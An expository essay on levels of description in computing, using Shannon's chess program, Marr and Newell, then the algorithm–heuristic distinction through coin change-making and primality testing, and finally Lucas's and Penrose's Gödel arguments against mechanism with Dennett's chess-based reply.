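# Levels of description and the predictability of computational systems

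## One program, several descriptions

A running computer program has more than one true description. An engineer can describe it as changing voltages, a programmer as a sequence of instructions, and its owner as an attempt to get something done. Each of these is a *level of description*, a vocabulary for stating what a system does without the detail of the levels below. The choice of level affects judgments about whether a program works and how predictable it is. For example, a machine can carry out every instruction correctly and still fail at the job its owner bought it for. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers of mind have written about how the descriptions fit together, and many of them have used chess programs as their example.

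In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) outlined how a general-purpose computer could play chess tolerably well. His paper was the basis for most early chess programs, according to the survey *Computer Chess and Search*. Stockfish, one of today's strongest chess programs, still searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches, though a neural network now supplies the scores, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page. Shannon did not write out his program in full, but his outline is detailed enough for a reader to follow a single move from start to finish.

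### One move, described four times

Suppose someone has built Shannon's machine, and it is playing White in the toy example from his paper, where White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each. The machine runs briefly and plays the first move on its list.

An engineer with an oscilloscope could describe this event as voltages rising and falling in circuits. A complete record of the voltages would leave out nothing physical, but hardly anyone could work out the chess position from it. David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, remarks that a person who probes a conventional computer and records its single elements is unlikely to discover what any given element is doing. The voltages matter when someone wants to know why the machine overheated, or why it did something its program does not account for. Allen Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*,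 points out that errors at a low level propagate upward and produce behaviour that nobody can explain in higher-level terms. In binary, for example, 9 is 1001 and 1 is 0001. If a queen's value of 9 is stored in memory and a faulty component flips the leading bit, the machine will from then on trade its queen as if it were a pawn, and reading the program will not show why.

A programmer would describe the same event as a list of instructions, which Shannon called orders. His imagined computer has a memory of numbered boxes. The order "A 372, 451, 133" makes it add the contents of boxes 372 and 451 and put the sum in box 133. The order "C 291, 118, 345" makes it compare boxes 291 and 118, continue to the next order if box 291 holds the larger number, and otherwise take its next order from box 345. The board is stored as 64 numbers between −6 and +6, with 1 for a white pawn, −6 for the black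 king and 0 for an empty square. This description leaves out both the voltages and what the numbers stand for, since order A would add grocery prices in the same way. It describes a *procedure*, a fixed set of steps that a machine carries out, considered apart from any purpose. A programmer needs it to find out which step comes next or whether the memory will suffice. Shannon estimated that the positions and lists of a search three moves deep would take about 3,000 bits.

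In the third description the machine searches through positions with a scoring rule. Shannon's illustrative rule, in a more compact notation than his, was

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3b + 3n + p − 0.5w + 0.1m + …

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, b for bishops, n for knights, p for pawns, w for pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward and isolated pawns) and m for legal moves. The dots stand for further terms that Shannon thought a full version should include. In Shannon's toy case, the machine scores the nine positions that can arise after one move by each side and assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores for White's three possible moves are +1, −7 and −6, so the machine plays the move that leads to +1. This description leaves out the boxes and orders, but it explains why the machine chose this move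 over the other two.

Finally, a spectator who knows chess but nothing about computers would say that the machine is trying to win. This description leaves out how the machine chooses its moves, but it explains what the moves are for and gives the spectator a basis for judging them good or bad.

Voltages, orders and search steps belong to *mechanical descriptions*, which cover a system's parts, states and rules of change but mention no goals. The spectator gives a *goal description*, which covers what the system is trying to achieve and what information it acts on. Shannon had to connect the two himself. Checkmate enters his formula only because he gave the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms together could reach, and he called this an artificial device. The connection can fail, as in the simplest version of the program, which considers its own move and ignores the reply. If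 the best-scoring capture on the board is a guarded pawn, the program takes it with its queen, because the score goes up by 1. Black then recaptures, and the score goes down by 9. The search followed its rule exactly, but the move was a terrible way to try to win.

### Success at what?

A *task* specifies which outputs count as success for each input, and the same procedure can guarantee success at one task but have little chance at another. Shannon noticed that the parts of his program that list legal moves would be enough to play legal chess if the machine chose among those moves at random. He played a few games against this strategy and usually gave checkmate in four or five moves. The random player is perfect at the task "make a legal move" but nearly hopeless at the task "win the game". Shannon put its chance of beating the grandmaster Mikhail Botvinnik at around one in 10⁷⁵.

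*Reliability* is how often a system succeeds at a stated task over a stated range of situations. The word has no definite meaning without both. People often leave them out, usually because everyone present has the same task and range in mind.

### Marr's three levels

Marr gave the best-known scheme for sorting such descriptions. He wanted to understand vision and had become convinced that recordings from single nerve cells would never explain it unless someone also worked out what problem the cells were solving. He used a supermarket cash register as his example.

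The top level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers take for granted about a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier or on whether they are paid for in two separate piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr observes that these conditions define addition, so the top level contains an argument that addition is the right thing to compute. The middle level covers the representation and the steps, such as decimal numerals and the schoolroom method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A cash register full of transistors and a child with a pencil may follow the same steps in quite different hardware. Marr's more extreme example is a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys,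 a children's construction set. It plays tic-tac-toe by a standard method that cannot lose.

Having exactly three levels isn't very important. Marr (1976) listed four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with an extra one for the steps as tied to particular mechanisms, and used only two in *Representing Visual Information*.

Chess is harder to fit into this scheme than the cash register because, with the voltages at the bottom and the search in the middle, two different functions could go at the top. The first is the function players want, which gives a correct move in every position. Shannon cites a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern which implies that every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, provided both sides play correctly, so a correct move always exists. In the simple game of Nim, a short calculation finds the correct move,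 and engineers had already built a machine that plays Nim perfectly. The second is the function the chess program computes, which gives the move with the best score a few moves ahead under a formula with roughly estimated weights. The function people want and the function the machine computes are the same for a cash register but differ for the chess program, and Shannon knew of no practical way to make the program compute the function players want.

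### Newell's knowledge level

Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from prediction. An observer credits an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge, then applies a single law, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The law does not specify the mechanism by which the agent does this. Newell called this kind of description the *knowledge level* and placed it directly above the level of programs and symbols. He held that the level really exists in the machine, and contrasted this view with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats a very similar description in terms of goals as a stance the observer takes.

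One of Newell's examples shows why this description is useful. People say that a chess program cannot avoid a tie because it doesn't know about repetition of positions. Shannon left that rule out of his outline for simplicity, so a machine built to his plan might be a queen ahead and still shuffle its pieces back and forth into a draw. The explanation "it doesn't know the rule" is correct and short, and it doesn't refer to boxes or orders.

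Chess also shows the weakness of the knowledge level. Newell accepted that crediting an agent with certain facts means crediting it with everything that follows from them. The right move in every chess position follows from the rules, so the principle of rationality, taken strictly, predicts that any program that has the rules and aims to win will play perfectly. In Shannon's description of a game between two perfect players, they survey the pieces for a moment, and then one resigns or they agree to a draw. Real programs and real people fall far short of that. Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete and said that entire ranges of behaviour can only be described at the level below. Thomas Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, later defined "knowledge level predictability" as a property that a system has when an observer can use Newell's principle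 to work out what it will do. A competent chess program has this property when there is a checkmate in one move, but mostly lacks it in a quiet middlegame.

### Layers of software

Programmers also speak of levels, but usually in a different sense. They write in a language such as Python or C, another program translates the text into machine code, and a processor executes the code. Each higher layer hides detail, so a Python programmer need not know where in memory a variable is stored. But the description at every layer consists of steps to carry out. Newell observes that a description at any of the ordinary levels, together with the starting conditions, completely determines what the system does, which is not true of the knowledge level. Marr's top level has no steps either, since it consists of a function and an argument that the function suits the job. A chess program is easier to read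 in Python than in machine code, but both versions are procedures, so the Python version is no closer to describing the program as "an attempt to win."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives a longer list of levels, with two above the procedures: the intention of the people who want the system, and the specification. A *specification* is the standard, written or implied, that people use to judge whether a system's behaviour is correct. A program that departs from its specification has a bug, even if the machine runs it faithfully, whereas a machine that departs from its program is malfunctioning.

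### Determinism and predictability

Shannon's basic machine is deterministic because it always makes the same move in the same position. The encyclopedia article *Determinism and Indeterminism* calls the core condition of determinism "unique evolution", which for a computer means that the present state fixes the next one. *Predictability* also involves an observer. It is how well someone with stated knowledge and computing power can say in advance, in a stated vocabulary, what a system will do.

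Knowing a program's rules and being able to predict its moves can each occur without the other. Shannon observed that the designer of a chess program could in principle calculate every move it will make, and so play as well as it does, but that the calculation would take too long. By his figures, a search three moves deep for each side involves about a billion positions, which a designer scoring one position per second would finish in a little over thirty years. If a program plays perfectly by following every line to the end of the game, its rules completely determine its first move, but nobody can name that move. Shannon counted 10¹²⁰ variations and calculated that finding the move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years of computing.

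An observer with a copy of the program and an equally fast computer can predict the original much better by running the copy. But the copy may not behave identically. On a computer-chess forum, syzygy (2023), in *Stockfish randomicity*, calls the determinism of a single-threaded chess program "fake", because changing the size of its table of stored positions is enough to change its moves. According to syzygy, no efficient method is deterministic when several threads search at once.

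A system can also be indeterministic and easy to predict. Shannon suggested letting the machine choose at random between moves of nearly equal score. An observer then cannot predict the next move, but can still confidently predict that the machine will beat a player who picks legal moves at random. Almost anyone could also predict the result of a match between a person and a present-day program, though few could predict the program's moves. Stockfish's developers write that the difference in strength has become so large that it can hardly be measured, since a human would first have to play long enough to collect a handful of draws and wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes that for humans and other finite agents, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

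Shannon had a practical reason for wanting the random element. Without it, an opponent who had found one winning line could win every game by repeating the same moves. The same paper lists "freedom from errors" among a machine's advantages over a human player, apart from errors due to deficiencies of the program. The machine without the random element has this advantage, since it adds and compares correctly and always picks the best-scoring move. Yet it loses every game to this opponent, which raises the question of whether it is reliable.

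## Algorithm and heuristic as relations to a task

Whether Shannon's machine is reliable depends on the task and on the range of games. Chess is too complicated for anyone to solve exactly, but giving change in a shop is simple enough.

Suppose a cashier always hands over the largest coin that is no bigger than the amount still due, until nothing is due. Programmers call this the greedy method. With American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, the cashier pays 41 cents as 25+10+5+1, which is the fewest coins possible. In a country with coins of 1, 3 and 4, a cashier following the same steps pays 6 as 4+1+1, when 3+3 would have been enough. This example comes from *Change problem*, a page on the programming wiki PEGWiki.

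### The definitions

A task can be written as a relation R(x, y), which holds when the output y counts as a success for the input x. For the cashier, x is an amount and y is a handful of coins. R(x, y) holds when the coins in y add up to x and no fewer coins could. An input may have more than one right answer. For example, with coins of 1, 3 and 4, both 4+4+1 and 3+3+3 are correct ways to pay 9.

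A procedure P is an *algorithm* for R if, for every input x, P halts with an output y such that R(x, y) holds. P is a *heuristic* for R if people use it because it often produces such an output, though it is not guaranteed to. Both definitions depend on R, so a procedure's steps alone don't determine whether it is an algorithm or a heuristic. In America, the cashier's rule is an algorithm for paying with the fewest coins, but in the other country it is only a heuristic.

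The older definitions collected by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy vary in how much they mention the task. Donald Knuth's 1973 list has five features: an algorithm terminates, has precisely defined steps, has inputs, has outputs, and uses steps basic enough for a person with pencil and paper. Getting the right answer isn't on the list, although Knuth's preamble mentions solving a type of problem. William Rapaport's summary of Knuth and his predecessors includes the task in its first line, where an algorithm is always "for executor E to accomplish goal G", and requires the algorithm to halt with G accomplished. Yuri Gurevich's analysis of step-by-step algorithms doesn't even require them to halt.

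The definition with R is closest to Rapaport's. Programmers often use "algorithm" more loosely, for any procedure precise enough to run. PEGWiki uses it this way when it says that for some coins "the greedy algorithm does not give a correct solution". That usage is fine, but it would make the greedy method both an algorithm and a heuristic, so "algorithm or heuristic?" would be a bad question to ask about it.

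The requirement to halt matters even for coins. PEGWiki points out that with only 3s and 4s, the greedy method cannot pay 6. The cashier hands over a 4 and has no coin small enough for the remaining 2. A cashier who followed "repeat until nothing is due" literally would never finish.

Any procedure P that always halts is an algorithm for at least one task. Let f(x) be P's output for x, and let the task be the relation R(x, y) that holds exactly when y = f(x). P then succeeds on every input. For example, with coins 1, 3 and 4, the cashier's rule is an algorithm for the task "pay with as many 4s as fit, then as many 3s as fit, then make up the rest in 1s", and paying 6 as 4+1+1 is correct for that task.

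### Sixteen amounts out of twenty

With American coins, the rule gives the fewest possible coins for every amount. A payment that uses the fewest possible coins contains at most four 1s, because a 5 could replace five of them, and at most one 5, because a 10 could replace two. It contains at most two 10s, because a 25 and a 5 could replace three. If it has two 10s, it has no 5, because a 25 could replace all three coins. The coins smaller than 25 therefore add up to at most 24, so the payment must use as many 25s as fit. The 1s and 5s add up to at most 9, so it also uses as many 10s as fit in what remains. The 1s add up to at most 4, so it uses a 5 if one still fits, which makes it the same payment that the cashier makes.

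With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the argument fails for the 3s. Two 3s are worth more than a 4, but replacing them with a 4 and two 1s uses three coins instead of two, so the best payment may include two 3s.

Between 1 and 20, the rule fails only at 6, 10, 14 and 18. If dividing the amount by 4 gives quotient q and remainder r, any payment needs at least q coins, or q+1 if r is not 0, because no coin is worth more than 4. The cashier hands over q 4s, plus nothing, a 1, two 1s or a 3 when r is 0, 1, 2 or 3 respectively. This matches the lower bound unless r is 2, when the cashier uses q+2 coins. In that case, replacing a 4 and the two 1s with two 3s saves a coin. The amount 2 is an exception because the cashier's payment contains no 4 to replace.

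| Coins | Amounts that customers ask for | Task | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 25 | any | fewest coins | all |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 to 5 | fewest coins | 5 of 5 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 to 20 | fewest coins | 16 of 20 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 6, 10, 14, 18 | fewest coins | 0 of 4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | any | correct total | all |

The cashier's steps are identical in every row. The figure of 16 out of 20 also assumes that every amount is equally common. If half the customers need 6 and the other half need 5, the rule succeeds half the time. A customer who wanted the rule to fail would ask for 6 on every visit, much as Shannon's opponent would keep repeating a winning line.

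Real coins can cause the same problem. *Optimality of Greedy Change-Making* (Wagon, 2011) gives the example of the old British system, whose coins were worth 1, 2, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 60 halfpennies. To pay 96 halfpennies (four shillings), the greedy method uses three coins, 60+24+12 (a half-crown, a shilling and a sixpence), when two 48s (florins) would be enough. The result is worse for an American cashier who runs out of 5-cent coins, because the greedy method then pays 40 cents with seven coins, 25+10+1+1+1+1+1, instead of four 10s.

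One procedure finds the fewest coins for any set of coins that includes a 1. It works out the best payment for 1, then for 2, and so on up to the amount required, each time trying every coin as the last one and looking up the best payment for the rest. To pay 6 with coins of 1, 3 and 4, it compares the best payments for 5, 3 and 2, which need two coins, one coin and two coins. It therefore ends with a 3, for a total of two coins. However, its list of best payments grows with the amount, whereas the greedy method needs only one division per type of coin. Pearson (2005), in *A polynomial-time algorithm for the change-making problem*, notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no known procedure solves it quickly in every case and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

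Pearson also found a fast test of whether the greedy method is optimal for a given set of coins, as it is for most real currencies. If the method fails for any amount, the smallest amount where it fails is greater than the third-smallest coin plus 1 and less than the sum of the two largest coins, so only amounts in that range need checking. For coins 1, 3 and 4, the range is between 5 and 7, so the only amount to check is 6.

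The rule can be both an algorithm and a heuristic for the same task. Suppose a cashier arrives in a country with unfamiliar coins and uses the rule because it has worked elsewhere. Somebody then runs Pearson's test and proves that the rule never fails with those coins. The rule was already an algorithm for the task when she used it, since that is a mathematical fact about the rule and the coins. It was also correct to call it a heuristic, because that word depends partly on what the rule's users have reason to expect.

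### What people have meant by "heuristic"

The word "heuristic" comes from the Greek for "I find". The mathematician George Pólya made it popular with *How to Solve It* (1945), a book for teachers and students that recommends strategies such as looking for an analogy, trying a special case and working backwards from the goal. Pólya used the word mainly for a subject of study, which Marc Romanycia and Francis Jeffry Pelletier, in "What is a heuristic?" (1985), paraphrase as a science of problem-solving that deals with useful but fallible mental operations. The strategies are rules of thumb. "Try a special case" doesn't specify which case to try or what to do afterwards, so it isn't a procedure, and the question of whether it is an algorithm for any task doesn't arise.

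In the 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon put heuristics into a computer, where every step has to be definite. Their program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. The RAND Corporation report *The Logic Theory Machine* contrasts the program's heuristic methods with "the systematic algorithms ordinarily employed in computation". This contrast is probably where many people got the idea that algorithms and heuristics are two different kinds of program.

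Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) write in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that their theorem-proving program and the task together uniquely determine what the machine does. In the same passage, they write that the program is not guaranteed to find a proof. It gives up after working for some time without success. In their first experiment, they gave it the axioms of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, then 52 of the book's theorems in order, and stored each theorem it proved for use in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52 (73%).

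That percentage depends on the order. With the earlier theorems in memory, the Logic Theorist proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When the researchers cleared its memory and gave it only the axioms, it failed to prove the theorem. When they added one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded after fifteen minutes. Extra theorems could also slow the program down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems available, because the program explored many dead ends, but about 15 minutes with only the axioms and one other theorem.

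The Logic Theorist is also an algorithm for the more modest task of printing a valid proof or giving up. It uses only valid rules of inference, so any proof it prints is valid. The alternative that guaranteed finding a proof was to search through all the possibilities. Newell and colleagues estimated that the best algorithm they had devised for this would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

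They also used "heuristic" for anything that cuts down a search, which is different from lacking a guarantee. Suppose their program, the Logic Theorist, has the axiom "p implies (q or p)" and is looking for a proof of "r implies (r or r)". A crude program would substitute expressions for p and q at random until something matched. The Logic Theorist works backwards from the goal, and since the goal starts with r, it substitutes r for p. No other substitution for p could have worked, so this shortcut saves a lot of effort and cannot miss a proof.

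Another of the program's shortcuts can make it miss a proof. Before attempting substitutions, the program selects theorems similar to the goal, based on features such as the number of different variables, and skips the rest, which in practice was about 90% of the list. But a substitution can change those features. Putting "p or q" for p in the axiom "(p or p) implies p" gives a valid theorem with two variables instead of one. A program that tries only theorems with matching features would skip the axiom that proves this theorem.

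Later definitions often combine these senses. The dictionary entry in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Heuristic* lists an aid to discovery, a device for reducing effort and a rule of thumb in a single sentence, then adds a definition that begins "A procedure or algorithm". Ana Laura Fonseca Patrón, citing Romanycia and Pelletier, reports that computer scientists generally use "heuristic" to mean a process or rule that gets to a practical solution, though not necessarily the best one. The cashier's rule fits this definition in the country with 3s and 4s. In America it is still a rule of thumb that saves effort, but it always gives the best solution there.

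People trust a rule of thumb because it worked before, so it matters how well past success carries over to new cases. Drawing on experiments with his discovery programs AM and EURISKO, Lenat (1981) suggested in *The Nature of Heuristics* that the power of heuristics comes from a kind of continuity: if a heuristic was useful in one situation, similar heuristics are likely to be useful in similar situations. This is plausible as a tendency, but the coin example shows that it depends heavily on what counts as similar. The rule fails at 6 but succeeds at 5 and 7, the nearest whole numbers. The amounts that resemble 6 in the relevant way are 10, 14 and 18, where the rule also fails, and a cashier who hadn't done the division would have no reason to group them together.

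### Approximate and random procedures

Some procedures are hard to classify as either algorithms or heuristics. Computer scientists call a procedure an *approximation algorithm* if it may miss the best answer but comes with a proof of how far off it can be. The cashier's rule is an example with coins 1, 3 and 4, because it never uses more than one coin too many, as the division by 4 showed. So if the task is "pay the correct total with at most one coin more than necessary", the rule is an algorithm in the full sense, and it succeeds at 6.

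Suppose a town wants cameras at its road junctions so that every street has a camera at one end at least. Finding the smallest number of cameras is another NP-hard problem. A quick method is to pick any street that has no camera at either end, put one at each end, and repeat until every street has at least one. This never uses more than twice the minimum, because the picked streets have no junctions in common. Any valid arrangement therefore needs a separate camera for each of them, and the method uses two. The method is a heuristic for "use the fewest cameras" and an algorithm for "use at most twice the fewest".

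How useful a weaker guarantee is depends on how far from optimal it allows the result to be. With coins of 1, 100 and 101, the greedy method makes 200 from one 101 and ninety-nine 1s, using a hundred coins instead of two 100s. A guarantee that it never uses more than fifty times the minimum number of coins would be of little use to a customer.

Random procedures are a harder case. Cryptographic software needs large prime numbers and commonly checks candidates with the Miller–Rabin test. To test an odd number n, the machine picks a random number below n, called the base, raises it to certain powers and looks at the remainders after division by n. A prime passes with every base. A composite number (one that is not prime) can also pass, but Michael Rabin proved that it does so with at most a quarter of the bases.

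For n = 9, the machine divides the base, its square and its fourth power by 9, and 9 passes if the first remainder is 1 or if any of the three is 8. Base 2 gives remainders of 2, 4 and 7, which proves that 9 is composite. 9 passes only with bases 1 and 8, so the chance of a mistake is two in eight. With twenty independent random bases, the chance that a given composite number passes every time is at most one in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

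Strictly, this is not an algorithm for deciding whether a number is prime, because it can accept a composite number as prime. It also breaks the mathematician A. A. Markov's 1954 condition that the instructions must leave no room for arbitrary choice. But calling it a heuristic would wrongly suggest that it has no guarantee. For every input x, the output satisfies R with at least a stated probability. Computer scientists call it a randomised algorithm, but the label matters less than the guarantee, which is quite different from the cashier's 16 out of 20.

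The cashier's figure is an average over customers, and an awkward customer can bring it down to zero. Rabin's bound holds for each number separately and averages only over the machine's random choices. Even someone who knows the whole program cannot find a composite number that passes more than a quarter of the time with one random base. This guarantee depends on the randomness. If the program always used base 2, the composite number 2047 (23 × 89) would pass every time, and anyone who knew that could make the program give a wrong answer whenever they liked.

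### Whether the distinction is empty

Every procedure that always halts is an algorithm for some task, so calling a procedure an algorithm is informative only if the task is stated. For example, a proof shows that the greedy method is an algorithm for paying with the fewest coins in American currency, while a counterexample shows that it isn't one when the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4.

The trivial version is trivial because somebody reads the task off the procedure afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a distinction between models and specifications drawn by the philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner. People correct a model when it doesn't match the system it describes, but they correct a system when it doesn't match its specification. A task read off from the procedure is a model in this sense, so the procedure can never fall short of it. The encyclopedia's example is a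 phone app that is meant to block calls from call centres but starts blocking the owner's own contacts. The app is an algorithm for blocking exactly the calls that it blocks, but it doesn't meet its specification.

The same objection comes up for "heuristic". On Satisfice, a software tester's blog, an anonymous commenter listed things that can help an expert solve a problem without guaranteeing a solution, including money, time and the Newton–Raphson method for solving equations. The blogger took the commenter's point to be that his definition of "heuristic" either included things that weren't heuristics or made everything a heuristic. The answer is in the title of his post, "Heuristic Value is a Relationship". Almost anything may be a heuristic for some problem, but very few things help with a particular one. For example, the cashier's rule doesn't help someone who has to pay 6, 10, 14 or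 18 with the fewest coins.

Sometimes, though, a researcher has to infer the task from the procedure. Psychologists who study reasoning have no specification to consult, so they have to work out what function people compute. According to van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, many cognitive scientists propose a function, discover that computing it would take impossibly long, and then suggest that people compute it with heuristics. The paper argues that such explanations don't work and that the scientists should revise the proposed function instead. The coin example suggests one reason to agree. The cashier who pays 6 as 4+1+1 computes a function that differs from the fewest-coins function at four amounts out of twenty, so it would be wrong to say that she computes the fewest coins by a heuristic. A psychologist who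 had identified the function she does compute could predict what she will do at those four amounts.

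## The argument from Gödel's theorem and the chess reply

Some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that human mathematicians recognise truths that no algorithm could prove, so their minds do not work by algorithms. The argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Dennett answered it by comparing mathematicians with chess programs.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further formulas from them. A proof is a derivation that follows the rules, and the axioms and rules are precise enough for a machine to check whether a derivation is a proof. The system is *consistent* if it never proves both a formula and its negation. Gödel's theorem applies to every consistent formal system that can handle addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

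Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that a formula about numbers could also be read as a formula about proofs. He then showed how to construct, for any such system F, a formula G(F) that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in F". If F proved G(F), it would also prove that G(F) is provable, because F has enough arithmetic to verify that a given proof exists. That is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), and since G(F) amounts to that claim, it is true.

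If F is inconsistent, it proves every formula, including G(F), which is then false. So the reasoning in the last paragraph shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can normally prove this conditional too, but by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds are machines. His argument has five steps.

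1. A machine has a definite stock of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine that fully modelled a human mind would have to be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, this machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
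5. The mind is therefore not this machine, and since the same reasoning works for any other machine, the mind is not a machine.

Adding a random element makes no difference, according to Lucas. A machine could choose its next step by counting decaying radium atoms, but only from the steps that the rules permit. Adding G(F) to the machine's axioms would produce a different machine with its own Gödel formula.

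Alan Turing had already objected that beating one machine in this way doesn't mean beating all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all at once. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine, and Lucas then has to find one thing that a mind can do and that machine cannot. Similarly, you can always name a number larger than the one someone else has named, even though no number is larger than every number.

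This is a good answer to Turing, but step 4 has a gap. Lucas needs a person to see that G(F) is true, whereas Gödel's reasoning shows only that it is true if F is consistent. The computer scientist John McCarthy made fun of this gap in *Comments on Dennett's The Abilities of Men and Machines* (1981), with an imagined exchange in which a man called Jones taunts a machine with a true sentence that it will never prove. The machine asks why he thinks the sentence is true, and Jones answers that it is true if the machine's arithmetic is consistent. The machine agrees but says it had hoped for a further reason to believe in its consistency, which Jones can't immediately give.

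Lucas knew about the problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that humans might be inconsistent machines, in which case the theorem would not apply to them. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes "rather than set policies". People withdraw one half of a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves anything. He also held that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, for instance because thought would be impossible without it. He may be right, but he applies a double standard, because he expects a formal proof from the machine and accepts an informal argument from the person.

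Turing offered another reply in his lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). The argument from Gödel's theorem to a limit on machines assumes that the machine never contradicts itself. A machine that sometimes guesses could assert the Gödel formula of the system it normally relies on, much as a person would, but it would occasionally assert something false.

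### Penrose's version

The Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Penrose (1990) says the book makes room within the laws of physics for a kind of action that no computer could properly simulate. He believed conscious thought might depend on such action, and he used Gödel's theorem to argue that mathematical insight goes beyond computation.

Penrose knew the objections to Lucas and tried to answer them. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, in *An undefended flank*, reconstructs his attempt roughly as follows. Suppose that mathematicians decide what is true by following an algorithm. If they could survey the algorithm and check that it delivers only truths, they could construct its Gödel formula and see that it was true too, which the algorithm could not do. So the algorithm must be too complicated for them to survey. But mathematicians insist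 on reducing each step of a proof to "something simple and obvious", and do not submit to obscure rules that they can never hope to understand. Penrose concluded that they are not following an algorithm.

Butterfield objects that an algorithm too complicated to survey is compatible with rigorous standards of proof. The Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program from the 1950s, is a modest example. Its method of choosing which theorems to try is complicated and fallible, but a reader can check every line of a proof it prints without knowing anything about that method. A brain might likewise find simple proofs by means nobody could survey. The logician Martin Davis, in a commentary printed with Butterfield's, adds that a machine can check proofs in ordinary logic by a completely algorithmic method, so he is not surprised that mathematicians who accept the same axioms also agree about proofs.

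### Checkmate without a guarantee

Dennett (1989), in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind*, is willing to suppose that no algorithm recognises all mathematical truths, but he denies that this tells us how mathematicians recognise the truths they do.

Chess is finite, because the rules end aimless games as draws, so a machine could in principle play perfectly by tracing every possible game. Like Shannon, Dennett regards this as hopeless in practice, and he thinks there is probably no practical algorithm for checkmate. Even so, good programs achieve checkmate quickly against almost anybody. Dennett wrote that you could safely bet your life that the best programs of 1989 would always beat him. These programs are algorithms for playing legal chess that happen to play it well enough to win. They don't count as algorithms for checkmate, because nothing guarantees that they will achieve it.

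So the following argument must be a bad one:

1. This program is extremely good at achieving checkmate.
2. No practical algorithm guarantees checkmate.
3. Therefore, the program's success at checkmate is not due to an algorithm.

Both premises are true of the programs Dennett meant, but the conclusion is false, because such a program only follows an algorithm. Penrose's argument has the same form, with mathematicians in place of the program and mathematical truth in place of checkmate. It fails because the first premise is about frequent success and the second is about a guarantee. The cashier with coins of 1, 3 and 4 is not guaranteed to pay with the fewest coins, but when she does, her success is due to her rule.

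The inference is no better when no algorithm exists, so Penrose's defenders could not rescue it by pointing out that chess has an algorithm, though an impractical one, while mathematical truth has none. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually halt. A simple guesser could still run each program for a million steps, answer "halts" if it has stopped by then, and otherwise answer "runs forever". If most of the programs it receives either finish quickly or get stuck in a loop, it will nearly always be right. It will be wrong about a program that counts to a billion and stops, but its many correct answers are still due to the procedure it follows.

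Dennett suggests that the brain's algorithm is most plausibly not one for recognising mathematical truth but one of many algorithms "for trying to stay alive". As a by-product, it became a superb but fallible recogniser of friends, food, good arguments and mathematical truths. He complains that Penrose often writes as if an algorithm had only the powers that someone could prove it to have in the worst case. An algorithm may do something 999 times out of a thousand without being guaranteed to do it.

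However, calling a program an "algorithm for playing legal chess" does not explain why it wins, since Shannon's random player is also an algorithm for legal chess and almost never wins. Explaining why a good program wins requires describing how it searches and how it scores positions. The phrase "an algorithm for trying to stay alive" has the same weakness, and such an algorithm is not strictly one for staying alive, since every animal eventually dies. Dennett has described what a brain's procedure might be good for, but he leaves open how the procedure recognises a theorem.

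### Endgame tables

Part of chess now has a practical algorithm. An endgame table lists every position with a small number of pieces, along with its result under perfect play. Programmers build the table backwards from the end of the game. They first mark every checkmate as a loss for the player to move. They then mark a position as a win if any legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. They repeat this step until they can mark nothing more, and the remaining positions are draws.

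Complete tables of this kind exist for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A program that looks up its moves in these tables is an algorithm for getting the best result the position allows. For example, a king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king in at most sixteen moves, and a program with the table will always do it. Shannon's machine, searching three moves ahead, would find the checkmate only once it was within that range.

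Even here, we have to specify whether the task includes the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some tables are computed without this rule, so they list as wins a few positions that an opponent could draw.

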